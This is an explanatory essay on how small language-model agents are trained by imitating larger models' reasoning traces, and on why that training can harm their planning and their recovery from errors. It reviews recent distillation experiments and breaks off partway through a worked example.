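# Why imitating large-model reasoning traces can distort a small agent's own planning and recovery

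## How small agents are trained on larger models' traces, and what the argument claims

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It writes a thought, takes an action through a tool such as a search engine or a code interpreter, reads the result, and repeats until it gives an answer or runs out of steps. Coding assistants that edit files and run tests work this way, as do programs that operate a web browser for a user. The strongest agents run on very large models, but many developers would prefer small ones. They commonly get them by fine-tuning, which means continuing a small model's training on records of a larger model, or sometimes a human expert, doing the same kind of task. The larger model or expert is called the teacher, the small model is called the student, and the practice is called agent distillation.

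Some researchers argue that this training teaches the student a way of reasoning that suits the teacher better than the student, and gives it no practice at dealing with its own mistakes. Whether they are right depends on several separate claims and on what "distort" means, since training can damage an agent's planning in more than one way.

### The agent loop

Most current agents follow a scheme that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) set out in *ReAct*. In this scheme, a thought only adds text to the context, which is everything the model reads before it writes its next thought or action. An action goes to the environment, which returns an observation. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, with its thoughts, actions and observations in order, and the reasoning trace is the thought text alone.

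Yao and colleagues wrote some example trajectories by hand. One answers a geology question: what is the elevation range of the area into which the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends? The agent can search for a Wikipedia article, look up a phrase in it, or finish with an answer. Condensed, it begins like this:

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
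|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the orogeny, then the area its eastern sector reaches, then that area's elevation. | search[Colorado orogeny] | The article's opening, which describes mountain building in and around Colorado. |
| 2 | Nothing here about an eastern sector, so look for the phrase. | lookup[eastern sector] | The eastern sector extends into the High Plains. |
| 3 | The elevation of the High Plains is still missing. | search[High Plains] | Text about the High Plains. |

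The remaining steps end with the answer, 1,800 to 7,000 feet. The thought at step 1 is a plan. At step 2, the agent responds to a search that fell short, which somewhat resembles recovery. Recovery means noticing an error already made and getting back to a path that can still succeed. It differs from prevention, which means not making the error.

Real tasks run much longer. A software repair can take 80 turns, according to *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025). The web agents in *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) write five things at every step: free-form thinking, a numbered plan, the number of the current plan step, a note to memory, and one browser command. Only the command reaches the browser. The software around the model keeps only the latest web page and everything the agent wrote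 earlier, so the agent's own text is its only record of earlier steps, and a wrong note at step 4 is still there at step 20.

### Why developers want small agents

The most obvious reason to use small agents is cost. Belcak and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, argue that many of the model calls inside an agent system are narrow and repetitive, and that small models are good enough for them. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) reports their estimate that serving a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, used a large hosted model for planning and code-writing in a working home-automation system and local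 models for everything else. This cost 28 percent of what they had paid when every call was hosted. A small agent running alone must do work close to the planning and code-writing that they left to the large model.

Privacy is another motive. Radovič, Canini and Pejović (2026) point out in *Should SLMs Be in the Driver's Seat?* that when an agent lists a user's emails, they enter its context, so with a cloud model they leave the device at the next step. A model that fits on a phone keeps them on the device. Small models need extra training because they run the agent loop badly off the shelf. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, Radovič and colleagues found that no model under five billion parameters finished more than 5.9 percent of the tasks.

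### Behaviour cloning, step by step

The standard method is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised fine-tuning to raise the probability of every thought and action in the teacher's trajectories. *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) gives a version that later work adopts, and *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (Cao, Sathe and colleagues, 2026) restates it.

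The developer first collects trajectories by giving the teacher a set of tasks and instructing it to work in cycles of thought, code and observation. Kang and colleagues collected one trajectory for each of 1,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from two documents, and 2,000 mathematics problems. The reasoning recorded in a trajectory may differ from the reasoning the teacher did. A closed commercial model may provide only a summary of its reasoning, as the teacher in *CoT-Proxy* (2026) does, and a small agent trained on that record learns to imitate the summary.

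The developer then filters the trajectories by success. For a question, the developer keeps a trajectory if the final answer is right. For a software repair, Lauffer and colleagues keep it only if the patch passes all the unit tests, which are small automatic checks of the code. Because this filter depends only on the final result, it keeps a trajectory in which the teacher made a serious mistake midway but recovered, and discards one that fails at the twentieth step after nineteen good ones.

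Then the developer masks the observations. These come from the environment, and a student that learned to produce them would be learning to imitate Wikipedia or a code interpreter. They stay in the context, where the student reads them, but they do not count towards the loss, the number that training tries to make small. (Practice was looser at the start. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on 3,000 correct trajectories and had them generate the observations too.)

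What remains is to minimise the negative log-likelihood of the teacher's thoughts and actions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BC}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\tau)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\log p_\theta(r_t, a_t \mid x, \tau_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the task, $\tau$ is a teacher trajectory from the filtered set $D$, and $H$ is the number of steps in $\tau$, or its horizon. At step $t$, $r_t$ is the thought, $a_t$ is the action, and $\tau_{<t}$ is everything that came earlier, including observations. The student's parameters are $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $D$. At each step of a teacher trajectory, training shows the student everything before that step and adjusts $\theta$ to raise the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next thought and action.

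Because the loss is logarithmic, it is much larger for tokens (words or pieces of words) to which the student gives a low probability. A token at probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one at 0.01 adds about 4.6. The student therefore moves towards each token in the teacher's trace in proportion to how unlikely it was to write that token itself, as the AI company Thinking Machines explains in *On-Policy Distillation*.

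This formula weights every token equally, whether it belongs to a thought or an action, even though a paragraph of thinking may precede a single click. It doesn't distinguish the words that determined the click from the rest. During training, the history is always the teacher's, so at step 12 the student reads eleven steps that the teacher wrote, whereas an agent running by itself reads eleven steps of its own.

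### On-policy and off-policy data

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action. A language model's policy is its set of probabilities over possible continuations. Training data are off-policy when the situations in them resulted from another model's choices, and on-policy when they resulted from the student's own. Behaviour cloning on teacher trajectories is entirely off-policy. Thinking Machines compares it to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, who plays excellent moves in positions a novice will rarely reach. Reinforcement learning, in which the student tries a task and receives a reward, is on-policy. So is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the output and is scored using the teacher's token probabilities.

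The labels "on-policy" and "off-policy" describe who produced the situation, not who wrote the answer. If a student takes ten steps and goes wrong, and a teacher then supplies the next thought and action, the situation is on-policy even though the teacher wrote the whole correction. Ishmam and Marino emphasize that supervision can match the student's situations and still be written in a style foreign to the student.

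### The argument in four premises

Ishmam and Marino object that imitation trains the student on states it has never visited, in a style that is not its own. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, describe gaps in reasoning ability and knowledge, with errors that then compound. The full argument is below, with the fourth premise as its conclusion.

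1. The loss copies how the teacher reasons as well as what it does.
2. The student may use that way of reasoning worse than its own.
3. Successful teacher trajectories rarely contain the situations that the student's errors create.
4. So the student plans and recovers worse than it would after training built on its own attempts.

Premise 1 is close to true by construction, because the loss sums over the thought tokens too. *RASFT* (2026) adds that an expert's solution is only one possible path to the answer, but the loss treats every token of it as the target, so a student gets no credit for a good route of its own. The formula doesn't establish how far the copying extends. A student might adopt the teacher's phrases and layout but still choose actions much as before. The premise also doesn't apply if a developer computes the loss on action tokens alone, because training then doesn't directly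 push the student's thoughts towards the teacher's.

Of the premises, Premise 2 most needs experiments. The case for it rests on the distinction in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) between correct and reachable traces. A correct trace leads to the right answer. In a reachable trace, each step is also one the student could plausibly have generated. A correct derivation that skips three lines of algebra is reachable only for some students. Lyu and colleagues describe two ways an agent can fail to learn from a teacher's trace. The small model either fails to reproduce the teacher's way of breaking up the task, or follows the teacher's plan but cannot carry out its actions. Human experts are no safer as teachers, because their solutions can be terse, and *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that they can impose a format that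 smaller models find hard to reproduce.

One objection is that all training makes improbable things probable, so a student may learn to make good use of a trace after a few thousand examples, even if it would never have written that trace before training. The phrase "worse than its own" also depends on the student having a way of working worth keeping, and a model that finishes almost no tasks before training has little to lose.

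Premise 3 has two causes. A strong teacher rarely makes the student's mistakes, and the success filter then removes attempts that failed because of a mistake. A transcript from Lauffer and colleagues illustrates what is missing as a result. A student with 32 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on 2,000 teacher trajectories, has to find out why yamllint, a checker for configuration files, mishandles a list of files to skip. It opens the right file within its first few turns, but then repeatedly reads through that file and its neighbours fifty lines at a time, and after 29 turns it still has not found the bug. It would help at that point for the student to write that it has already read all this and should test a guess, but a competent teacher is rarely in a situation that calls for writing that.

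Lauffer and colleagues stress that an agent's earlier thoughts are part of its input at every later step, so a clumsy thought can give the student inputs unlike its training data even when the environment has not changed. They call this mismatch covariate shift, and in the worst case the errors it causes grow faster than the length of the task.

A trajectory that passes the filter occasionally includes a recovery from a mistake. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, Luo, Wang and colleagues describe an invented repair job in which the teacher applies too broad a patch, sees the full test suite fail, reverts the patch and writes a narrower one. That trajectory would pass the filter. How much a student could learn from it depends on whether the student's mistakes resemble the teacher's.

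Premise 4 compares cloning with training the same model on its own attempts. A cloned agent could do worse than one trained that way and still be far better than the untrained model. The premises alone don't establish the conclusion, which also requires that the student's attempts be worth learning from. A model that fails at the first step produces little that a teacher could correct. Lyu and colleagues, and Ishmam and Marino, begin with a round of ordinary cloning for roughly this reason, so the practical choice is often between cloning alone and cloning followed by something else.

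The argument also combines two problems that can be fixed separately. Premises 1 and 2 are about style, and premise 3 is about coverage. Rewriting the teacher's traces in the student's style would address the first problem, but it wouldn't add any situations in which the student had gone wrong. Adding teacher corrections to the student's own failed attempts would supply those situations, but the style problem would remain unless the teacher also phrased the corrections in the student's style.

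### Three readings of "distort"

One reading of the argument is that training replaces a habit that worked. Kang and colleagues raise a concern of this kind. Models tuned on step-by-step solutions tend to start by setting out what the problem requires, whereas agent-style thoughts often start by announcing a calculation. A student trained on agent-style thoughts might therefore stop laying out the problem first. To show this, an experimenter has to compare the student before and after training on the same tasks, and show that the habit was there beforehand and helped. A lower score than another trained model is not evidence that the student lost a useful habit.

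Distortion can also mean that the student copies a habit that does not work for it, such as writing plans like the teacher's that it cannot carry out. Testing for this requires training two copies of the student with the same method, one on the teacher's traces and the other on traces that solve the same problems in a way closer to the student's own. The untrained student is the wrong baseline because it may have been unable to do the task at all.

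Another possibility is that the student never practises recovering from errors, so training leaves out a habit it needs rather than overwriting a good one or teaching an unsuitable one. Researchers can test this by comparing imitation with a method that trains the student in situations its own actions produced, using the same teacher and a similar budget. An agent that makes fewer errors will finish more tasks even if it is no better at recovering from them, so a fair test of recovery starts both agents from the same situation after something has already gone wrong.

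The yamllint transcript fits all three explanations, so it isn't enough on its own to determine which is right. The student may have had a habit of stopping to test its guesses and lost it in training. It may be copying a teacher's thorough reading of files without being able to use what it reads. Or it may never have learned when to stop.

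## Reasoning in another model's style

Premise 2, that a student may use the teacher's way of reasoning worse than its own, could be true for two reasons. The first is ability, as the teacher's steps may be beyond the student in any wording. The second is style, where the student could manage every step but reasons worse when it uses the teacher's phrases, layout, order of work and habits of checking. The experiments that isolate style mostly use single answers to maths, science and coding questions. Because these tasks have no environment to react to, a lower score must come from the student's own writing, but applying this result to an agent that plans over dozens of turns requires a further inference.

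### How much an unlikely token costs

Each token the teacher wrote adds $-\ln p$ to the cloning loss, measured in nats, where $p$ is the probability the student gave that token. Suppose that, midway through an equation, the student gives 50 percent to "So" and 0.5 percent to "Alternatively". The token adds 0.69 nats if the teacher wrote "So" and 5.3 nats, nearly eight times as much, if the teacher wrote "Alternatively".

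The effect on the student varies less from token to token than the loss does. The upward push on a token is proportional to $1-p$, which is 0.995 for "Alternatively" and 0.5 for "So", a factor of about two. For a token the student already predicts at 99 percent, the push is only 0.01, so one very unlikely token affects the student about as much as a hundred of these.

*In Their Own Words* (Kim, Seo and Lee, 2025) reports how common such tokens are in s1K-1.1, a set of solutions that the large model DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 1,000 hard problems. The student, Qwen3-0.6B (600 million parameters), assigned a probability below 1 percent to 6.7 percent of the tokens. Each of these adds at least 4.6 nats of loss, so together they contribute at least 0.31 nats per token when averaged over all tokens. The typical trace had a perplexity of 2.36 for this student. Perplexity is the exponential of the average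 loss per token, so the average loss was about 0.86 nats. Roughly one token in fifteen therefore accounted for more than a third of the loss.

If these tokens do harm, giving them less weight should help. One method, DFT, multiplies each token's loss by the probability the student gives it. "Alternatively" then adds 0.026 nats and "So" adds 0.35, which reverses their order. Another method, ProFiT, masks the unlikely tokens. *RASFT* compares both with plain fine-tuning on 10,000 worked maths solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 10.7 percent on six maths benchmarks before training, 13.5 after plain fine-tuning, 24.2 with DFT and 23.8 with ProFiT. On one of the six, OlympiadBench, plain fine-tuning lowered the score from 13.2 to 10.3, while DFT raised it to 22.4. This is good evidence that fitting every token equally wastes much of what the student could learn from the solutions. It is weaker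 evidence about style, because both methods also make the updates smaller, which might have helped by itself.

### Chat replies from a different model

Prasanna, Xu, Westover, Stastny and Hebbar (2026) looked for an effect of style when the training data was unrelated to the test. They fine-tuned a student on a teacher's replies to Alpaca, a set of everyday chat prompts, then gave the student 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) builds on this study in part of its work.

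The students mostly kept their scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge where each answer is a single token. Some of them did much worse on MATH-500 and on Olympiad problems, which need a long chain of reasoning. Within MATH-500, scores fell more on the harder levels. Alpaca contains a few simple maths problems, but removing them made no difference.

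Large students also lost ability, including a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, a Llama model with 70 billion, and DeepSeek-V3.1. The limited capacity of small models therefore cannot fully explain the loss.

Prasanna and colleagues considered four explanations, one of which was that students become weaker by copying weaker models. Weak teachers did tend to do more damage, but Qwen students also got worse after training on replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which were stronger than the students. A line fitted across the teacher-student pairs predicted substantial damage even when teacher and student were equally good.

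Perplexity correlated only weakly with the damage, which is evidence against another explanation, that high-perplexity text changes the student's weights erratically. Prasanna and colleagues also fine-tuned students on a teacher's lists of three-digit numbers, which had higher perplexity than the chat replies but did much less harm.

The harm from fine-tuning on another model's text is hard to explain as general noise in the weights, because noise should hurt the student everywhere. In one experiment, a student was trained on an equal mix of its own replies and the teacher's, with a different label in the prompt for each. When the test prompt carried the label for its own replies, the student did maths as well as before. With the teacher's label, it did worse, so the same weights could produce both ways of working.

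They favour the explanation that the student takes on a style in which it reasons poorly. For example, Qwen models normally lay out their maths with headings and typeset formulas, but they stopped doing so after training on replies from Llama-8B, which seldom uses this formatting in chat.

Their best evidence is how easily the damage reverses. They fine-tuned the damaged student on a small number of chat replies it had written before it was trained on the teacher's outputs. None of the replies concerned the benchmarks, but the maths scores usually recovered quickly. So few chat replies can't have taught competition mathematics from scratch, so the ability must still have been there.

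The researchers also started the damaged Qwen model's answers with opening passages written by the original Qwen. Any model does better when given part of a good solution, so they gave Llama models the same help for comparison. The damaged Qwen improved much faster than the Llama models.

The experiment most relevant to agents used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a separate stretch of reasoning. Prasanna and colleagues trained them on the teacher's replies with reasoning switched off, then switched it on for the test. These models lost less ability. Computing an agent's loss only on its actions might protect it in a similar way, although we can't tell from chat data whether it would benefit as much.

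A last test placed examples of the teacher's replies in the prompt during training and removed them afterwards. This was meant to make the student tie the new style to those examples instead of adopting it generally. It protected Qwen-235B and DeepSeek somewhat, and Llama-70B and Qwen-4B less. Examples in Qwen's own style never helped.

Prasanna and colleagues call each piece of evidence weak by itself, and most of the evidence also fits a rival explanation, that the student has learned to answer briefly. Such a student would do less working on an Olympiad problem, whatever phrases it uses, and its own earlier replies would restore the longer working. Their definition of style includes steps and checks as well as wording, so it covers this case too. But reasoning too little is a different problem from reasoning at length in a style the student handles badly.

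The wording itself seems to matter little. Students also learned from replies they had written themselves when told to talk like a pirate, and their scores barely changed, except on IFEval, which penalises some of the mannerisms. This style is far from how these models normally write, but the reasoning steps were presumably still their own.

The damage was also shallow in another sense. When given up to 64 attempts at each Olympiad problem, a damaged Qwen model scored closer to the original, though still slightly below it. Most of these experiments trained only a small set of added weights. When Prasanna and colleagues trained all the weights, the Qwen students still recovered fully and Llama-70B recovered only in part. These results fit the first reading of "distort", in which training replaces a habit that worked, though many small agents have no such habit to lose.

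The teachers in that study differed from the students in both content and style. De la Fuente and Conmy held the content nearly fixed. They started with replies by GPT-4.1 that expressed a particular trait, such as concern for animal welfare, and had either GPT-4.1 or the student, Qwen3.5-4B, rewrite them. Training on the student's rewrites preserved more accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than training on GPT-4.1's. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model than GPT-4.1, also lowered the score, while those by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger relative of the student, preserved about as much accuracy as the student's own. This suggests that closeness to the student's style mattered more than the quality of the writer. However, GPT-4.1's rewrites instilled the trait more strongly than the student's did.

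A related experiment suggests how to avoid some of that harm. Qwen3-32B had lost accuracy on GPQA after training on Claude's reasoning and replies. De la Fuente and Conmy repeated the training with Qwen3-32B's own answers to generic instructions mixed in, which recovered most of the lost accuracy while keeping the behaviour they wanted to teach. Mixing in Claude Sonnet's answers to the same instructions didn't restore accuracy. When they added Qwen3-32B's own answers only after the main training, accuracy recovered but the new behaviour faded. A developer who trains an agent to imitate another model and then tries to restore its old style might likewise undo part of what it has learned.

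### Correct human solutions and flawed model ones

Human experts also write in a style unfamiliar to the student model, but their solutions are usually correct. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested how much that correctness helps the student. They had Gemma-2-27B, a mid-sized model, write 64 solutions to each problem in several standard sets, and sorted the solutions by whether the final answer was right. Then they fine-tuned smaller models on human solutions, on model solutions with right answers, or on model solutions with wrong answers. The table gives the best accuracy each student reached during training, in percent.

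| Benchmark | Student | Human solutions | Model solutions, wrong answers | Model solutions, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | Gemma-2-2B | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| MATH (competition maths) | Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| MATH | Gemma-2-9B | 30 | 32 | 34 |
| MBPP (short programs) | Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 43 | 49 |
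| MBPP | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 45 | 47 |

Training on wrong model solutions beat training on correct human ones in every row, sometimes by a lot. The small margins deserve caution, since two points on the 500-question MATH test is ten questions. Gemma-2-2B scored 17 percent on that test with four worked examples in its prompt, and training on thousands of human solutions did not raise its score above that.

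A solution with a wrong final answer can still be mostly sound. Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma-2-27B's wrong solutions and judged that six had only minor problems. They also read ten solutions with right answers and judged four to be fundamentally flawed. In one of these, the model had to count the ways to choose four courses. It counted some combinations twice and left others out, and reached the correct total of nine by luck.

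In a test meant to separate style from content, Gemma-2-27B was asked to paraphrase the human solutions without adding any detail. Training on the paraphrases instead of the originals raised Gemma-2-2B's score on MATH from 17 to 20 percent and Gemma-2-9B's from 30 to 37, which was higher than Gemma-2-9B scored with any of the model-written solutions. On MBPP, Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 28 to 46 percent. These gains are hard to explain by correctness, since the human solutions were already correct, or by perplexity, which fell only from 3.996 to 3.873 on the MATH solutions. Either a change that matters a good deal can show up as only a small drop in perplexity, or the paraphrases helped in a way that perplexity doesn't measure, for instance by spelling out steps despite the instruction.

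Closeness to the student's style can't make up for bad content. Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B write thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with solutions that had right answers. Gemma-2-2B scored 18 percent on MATH when a quarter of the data was flawed and 8 percent when all of it was. The loss at the start of training was between 0.55 and 0.59 for all the mixtures, compared with 0.86 for the human solutions. A developer who chose data by initial loss alone would have picked even the entirely flawed set over correct human work. Correctness also mattered on Countdown, a puzzle in which the student must combine given numbers to reach a target. Students scored 34 to 38 percent after training on solutions with right answers, and 16 to 21 percent after training on solutions with wrong ones.

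Another model's text helped here but did harm in Prasanna and colleagues' study, which differed in both its comparison and its students. Prasanna and colleagues compared models before and after training, and their students had already been trained extensively in how to reason. Chandra and colleagues compared one kind of solution with another, using students fresh from pretraining that had no settled way of reasoning to lose. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already solved 53 percent of the MATH problems, gained little on MATH from any of the solutions.

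### Having the student rewrite the demonstration

If a foreign style is part of the problem, a developer can keep the teacher's content and change the style. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) does this with human experts' solutions. Its method, DAIL, addresses the gaps experts leave because they write for human readers. A published geometry solution may use the fact that an angle is acute without proving it, because a trained reader sees why. A model that imitates such solutions learns to skip work it needs to do.

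DAIL starts with a frozen copy of the student, called the guide, that has the expert's solution in its prompt. The guide writes out a full solution as though it were solving the problem unaided. This is enough for ordinary chat models, but with models that reason at length, the guide tends to mention the solution it has been shown and checks its work less often than usual. For these models, Mendes and colleagues have the student write the trace without seeing the solution. Each token stays if the guide gives it at least a set probability, and otherwise the guide replaces it. The resulting trace keeps the student's usual doubting and checking and still reaches the expert's answer.

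There is a catch, which is that a writer who knows the result can bluff its way to it. The guide sometimes forces a derivation to match the expert's next line. To discourage the student from copying this, Mendes and colleagues add a second frozen copy that sees only the expert's intermediate results, with the reasoning between them removed, and so tends to jump from one to the next. The student's training then minimises

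$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M_\theta \,\|\, M_{\text{guide}}\big)-\gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M_\theta \,\|\, M_{\text{jump}}\big)\right]$$

$M_\theta$ is the student's set of probabilities for the next token at position $t$ of a rewritten trace, and the other two sets come from the frozen copies. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term pulls the student towards the guide, and the second pushes it away from the copy that jumps, with strength $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

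Mendes and colleagues tried this on 417 past American Invitational Mathematics Examination problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed to solve in 32 attempts each. Fine-tuning directly on the human solutions made the model worse. DAIL improved it on harder competition benchmarks, and across their experiments it raised the chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts by up to 31 percent. After training on 669 Olympiad proofs, Qwen3 models performed roughly as well as before with half as many tokens.

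Two of the DAIL comparisons show that matching the student's style isn't sufficient. In one, the student saw only the final answer and wrote its own reasoning to reach it. Training on that text lowered performance, even though it was entirely in the student's style. In the other, the student imitated the rewritten expert solutions with the ordinary cloning loss. It did very well on the training problems but badly on new ones, because it had learned the bluffs along with the reasoning. DAIL's success therefore supports the claim that human solutions need translating, but the expert's ideas and the changed loss also contributed to it.

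Kim and colleagues rewrite a model's traces instead, with a method they call reverse speculative decoding. The two models build each trace together, token by token:

1. The teacher proposes the next token.
2. If the student gives that token a probability of at least 1 percent, the token stays.
3. If not, the student draws a token of its own to replace it.
4. The teacher continues from the text as it now stands.

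Kim and colleagues repeated this up to 16 times per problem and kept a trace that reached the right answer. The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. It could solve 234 of the 1,000 problems alone, and the joint procedure solved 180 of those. Where the procedure failed, they kept the first 128 tokens of the attempt so the student could at least learn how to begin.

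The untrained Qwen3-0.6B averaged 25.95 percent on four benchmarks. Direct training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions lowered the average to 20.64, a relative loss of 20.5 percent. Training on the jointly written traces raised it to 27.21, a relative gain of 4.9 percent but only 1.3 points. A later version of the work, *Reasoning Traces Tailored for Small Models*, renames the method Interleaved-Policy Distillation and reports a larger gain for the same student, from 24.55 to 29.72 on seven benchmarks.

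More than half of the original loss came from one benchmark, GPQA Diamond, where the score fell from 24.75 to 12.88. The questions have four options, so the untrained model was doing no better than guessing. A score of about half that suggests the trained model often failed to give an answer. The drop on MATH-500, from 65.4 to 58.2, is better evidence that its reasoning got worse.

The student replaced the teacher's choice on only 0.64 percent of tokens. In traces that the teacher wrote alone, 2.98 percent of tokens had a probability below 1 percent for the student, compared with 0.09 percent in the joint traces. A few replacements evidently steer the teacher's later text towards what the student would write, because the teacher has to continue from the student's words. The later version found that masking unlikely tokens in finished traces doesn't work as well as the method, perhaps because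 masking removes a token from the loss but leaves the text that the teacher based on it.

These traces don't seem to work by being simpler. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of excerpts on the same problem and found reasoning of similar complexity. Simpler traces should also have helped other small models, but Qwen3-1.7B fell from 39.3 to 34.8 percent on traces made for its smaller relative, almost exactly as far as it fell on DeepSeek-R1's own. It rose to 41.8 percent with traces made for it. Llama-3.2-1B barely improved even with traces made for it, from 8.50 to 8.59 percent. Its natural reasoning is about a quarter as long as Qwen's, and fitting traces to a student's usual reasoning can't do much when that reasoning is poor. A foreign style doesn't always hurt, since Qwen3-4B improved from 43.1 to 45.0 percent with direct training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

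### Whether unlikely tokens predict the damage

According to Kim and colleagues, the strongest predictor of failed learning is the share of the teacher's tokens to which the student assigns a probability below 1 percent. Prasanna and colleagues found that perplexity was a weak predictor of damage. Both metrics measure how improbable the teacher's text is for the student, so the findings seem at first to conflict.

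Part of the difference is that perplexity is an average, which can hide a few extreme tokens. A trace in which every token has a probability of 50 percent has a perplexity of 2. So does a trace in which nine out of ten tokens have a probability of 83 percent and the tenth has 0.5 percent, even though every tenth token is below 1 percent.

Kim and colleagues' results support their measure less clearly than they suggest, at least when GPQA Diamond is included. The table lists their training sets for Qwen3-0.6B by the share of unlikely tokens.

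| Training traces | Tokens below 1% | Average, four benchmarks | Average without GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | – | 25.95 | 26.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 6.70% | 20.64 | 23.22 |
| 7B teacher alone | 2.98% | 20.34 | 23.02 |
| Joint, 0.3% threshold | 2.02% | 24.45 | 24.91 |
| Student proposes, teacher approves | 0.72% | 20.88 | 26.45 |
| Joint, 1% threshold | 0.09% | 27.21 | 27.36 |
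| Joint, 10% threshold | 0.06% | 26.41 | 26.93 |
| Joint, 3% threshold | 0.04% | 26.39 | 27.11 |
| Student alone | 0.00% | 25.80 | 27.08 |

On the four benchmarks combined, the traces with 0.72 percent unlikely tokens did much worse than those with 2.02 percent. But that result includes a score of 4 percent on GPQA Diamond, where the student trained on the 0.72 percent traces often reached its length limit before giving an answer. On the three maths benchmarks, every set with at least 2 percent unlikely tokens left the student worse than before training, and every set with less than 1 percent left it the same or slightly better. This is fairly good support for the measure, though it comes from eight training sets and a single student. The sets also differ in size and in who wrote them, so the share of unlikely tokens may partly reflect some other difference between them.

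Training on the lists of numbers did little damage, probably because they contain no reasoning for the student to imitate. There are 900 three-digit numbers, so a truly random one has a surprisal of about 6.8 nats however good the student is. The result is therefore evidence against the view that improbable text is harmful in itself. In solutions, by contrast, Kim and colleagues observe that many improbable tokens sit where the reasoning could branch, at a connecting word that opens a new line of thought. If so, these tokens matter because they change how the student reasons, and their low probability is a sign of that.

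Text that is too familiar to a student teaches it little. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, trained five students on solutions by eleven teachers to the same 5,000 maths problems. For Qwen2.5-7B, solutions by the teacher Magistral-Small had an average loss of 0.55 nats per token, where lower loss means more familiar text, and the trained student scored 47.6 percent on four maths benchmarks. It scored 52.0 percent after training on solutions by Qwen3-8B, which had a loss of 0.65 nats, but only 42.7 percent with those by GPT-OSS-20B, at 1.36 nats. The best data was between the extremes of familiarity, and the teacher's own ability was a poor predictor of which data would work best.

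Their alternative measure also uses a token's rank, its place in the student's list of candidates from most to least probable:

$$\mathrm{RSR}=\frac{\sum_k \mathrm{rank}(t_k)}{\sum_k -\ln p(t_k)}$$

A token to which the student assigns a probability of 0.5 percent has a surprisal of 5.3 nats, whether it is the student's third choice or its eightieth. The ratio for that token alone, however, is 0.6 in the first case and 15 in the second. A low ratio therefore identifies text that the student would not usually write but could plausibly write. Across the five students, the ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with performance after training, better than any measure based on probability alone. Yang and colleagues used students fresh from pretraining, so a developer can use the ratio to choose the traces that will teach such a model most. Their result does not establish whether the ratio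 also predicts damage to a model that already reasons well.

The damage also depends on how hard the developer trains, so no measure of the traces alone can settle that question. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that the amount a model forgets depends on how far its probabilities on the new task have moved from the original model's, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The same traces could move a student a long way or only slightly, depending on the training. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* that a smaller learning rate, which makes each update smaller, greatly reduced the loss of general ability with little harm to the new skill, though it didn't always eliminate the loss. Kim and colleagues trained on all their datasets the same way, with 15 passes at a single learning rate, so the ranking between them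 is fair. But gentler training might have lowered Qwen3-0.6B's score by much less than a fifth.

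## Plans the student cannot carry out

A student may be unable to do what the teacher's trace describes. Lyu and colleagues call this a reasoning gap when the student cannot break up the task as the teacher does, and a knowledge gap when it can state the plan but lacks a fact or skill that one of the steps requires. The difference matters because a tool can often supply missing knowledge, but a student that breaks the task up wrongly will use its tools on the wrong subtasks. Most of the evidence on both gaps comes from maths problems, though one study covers search agents and another includes software repair.

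### A search the teacher could skip

The question about the Colorado orogeny shows how a knowledge gap can arise. An agent that knows no geology has to look up where the eastern sector extends before it can search for that area's elevation. Suppose a large teacher remembers that the area is the High Plains. Its first thought is that it needs the elevation of the High Plains, and its first action is search[High Plains]. Its answer is right, so the success filter keeps the trajectory.

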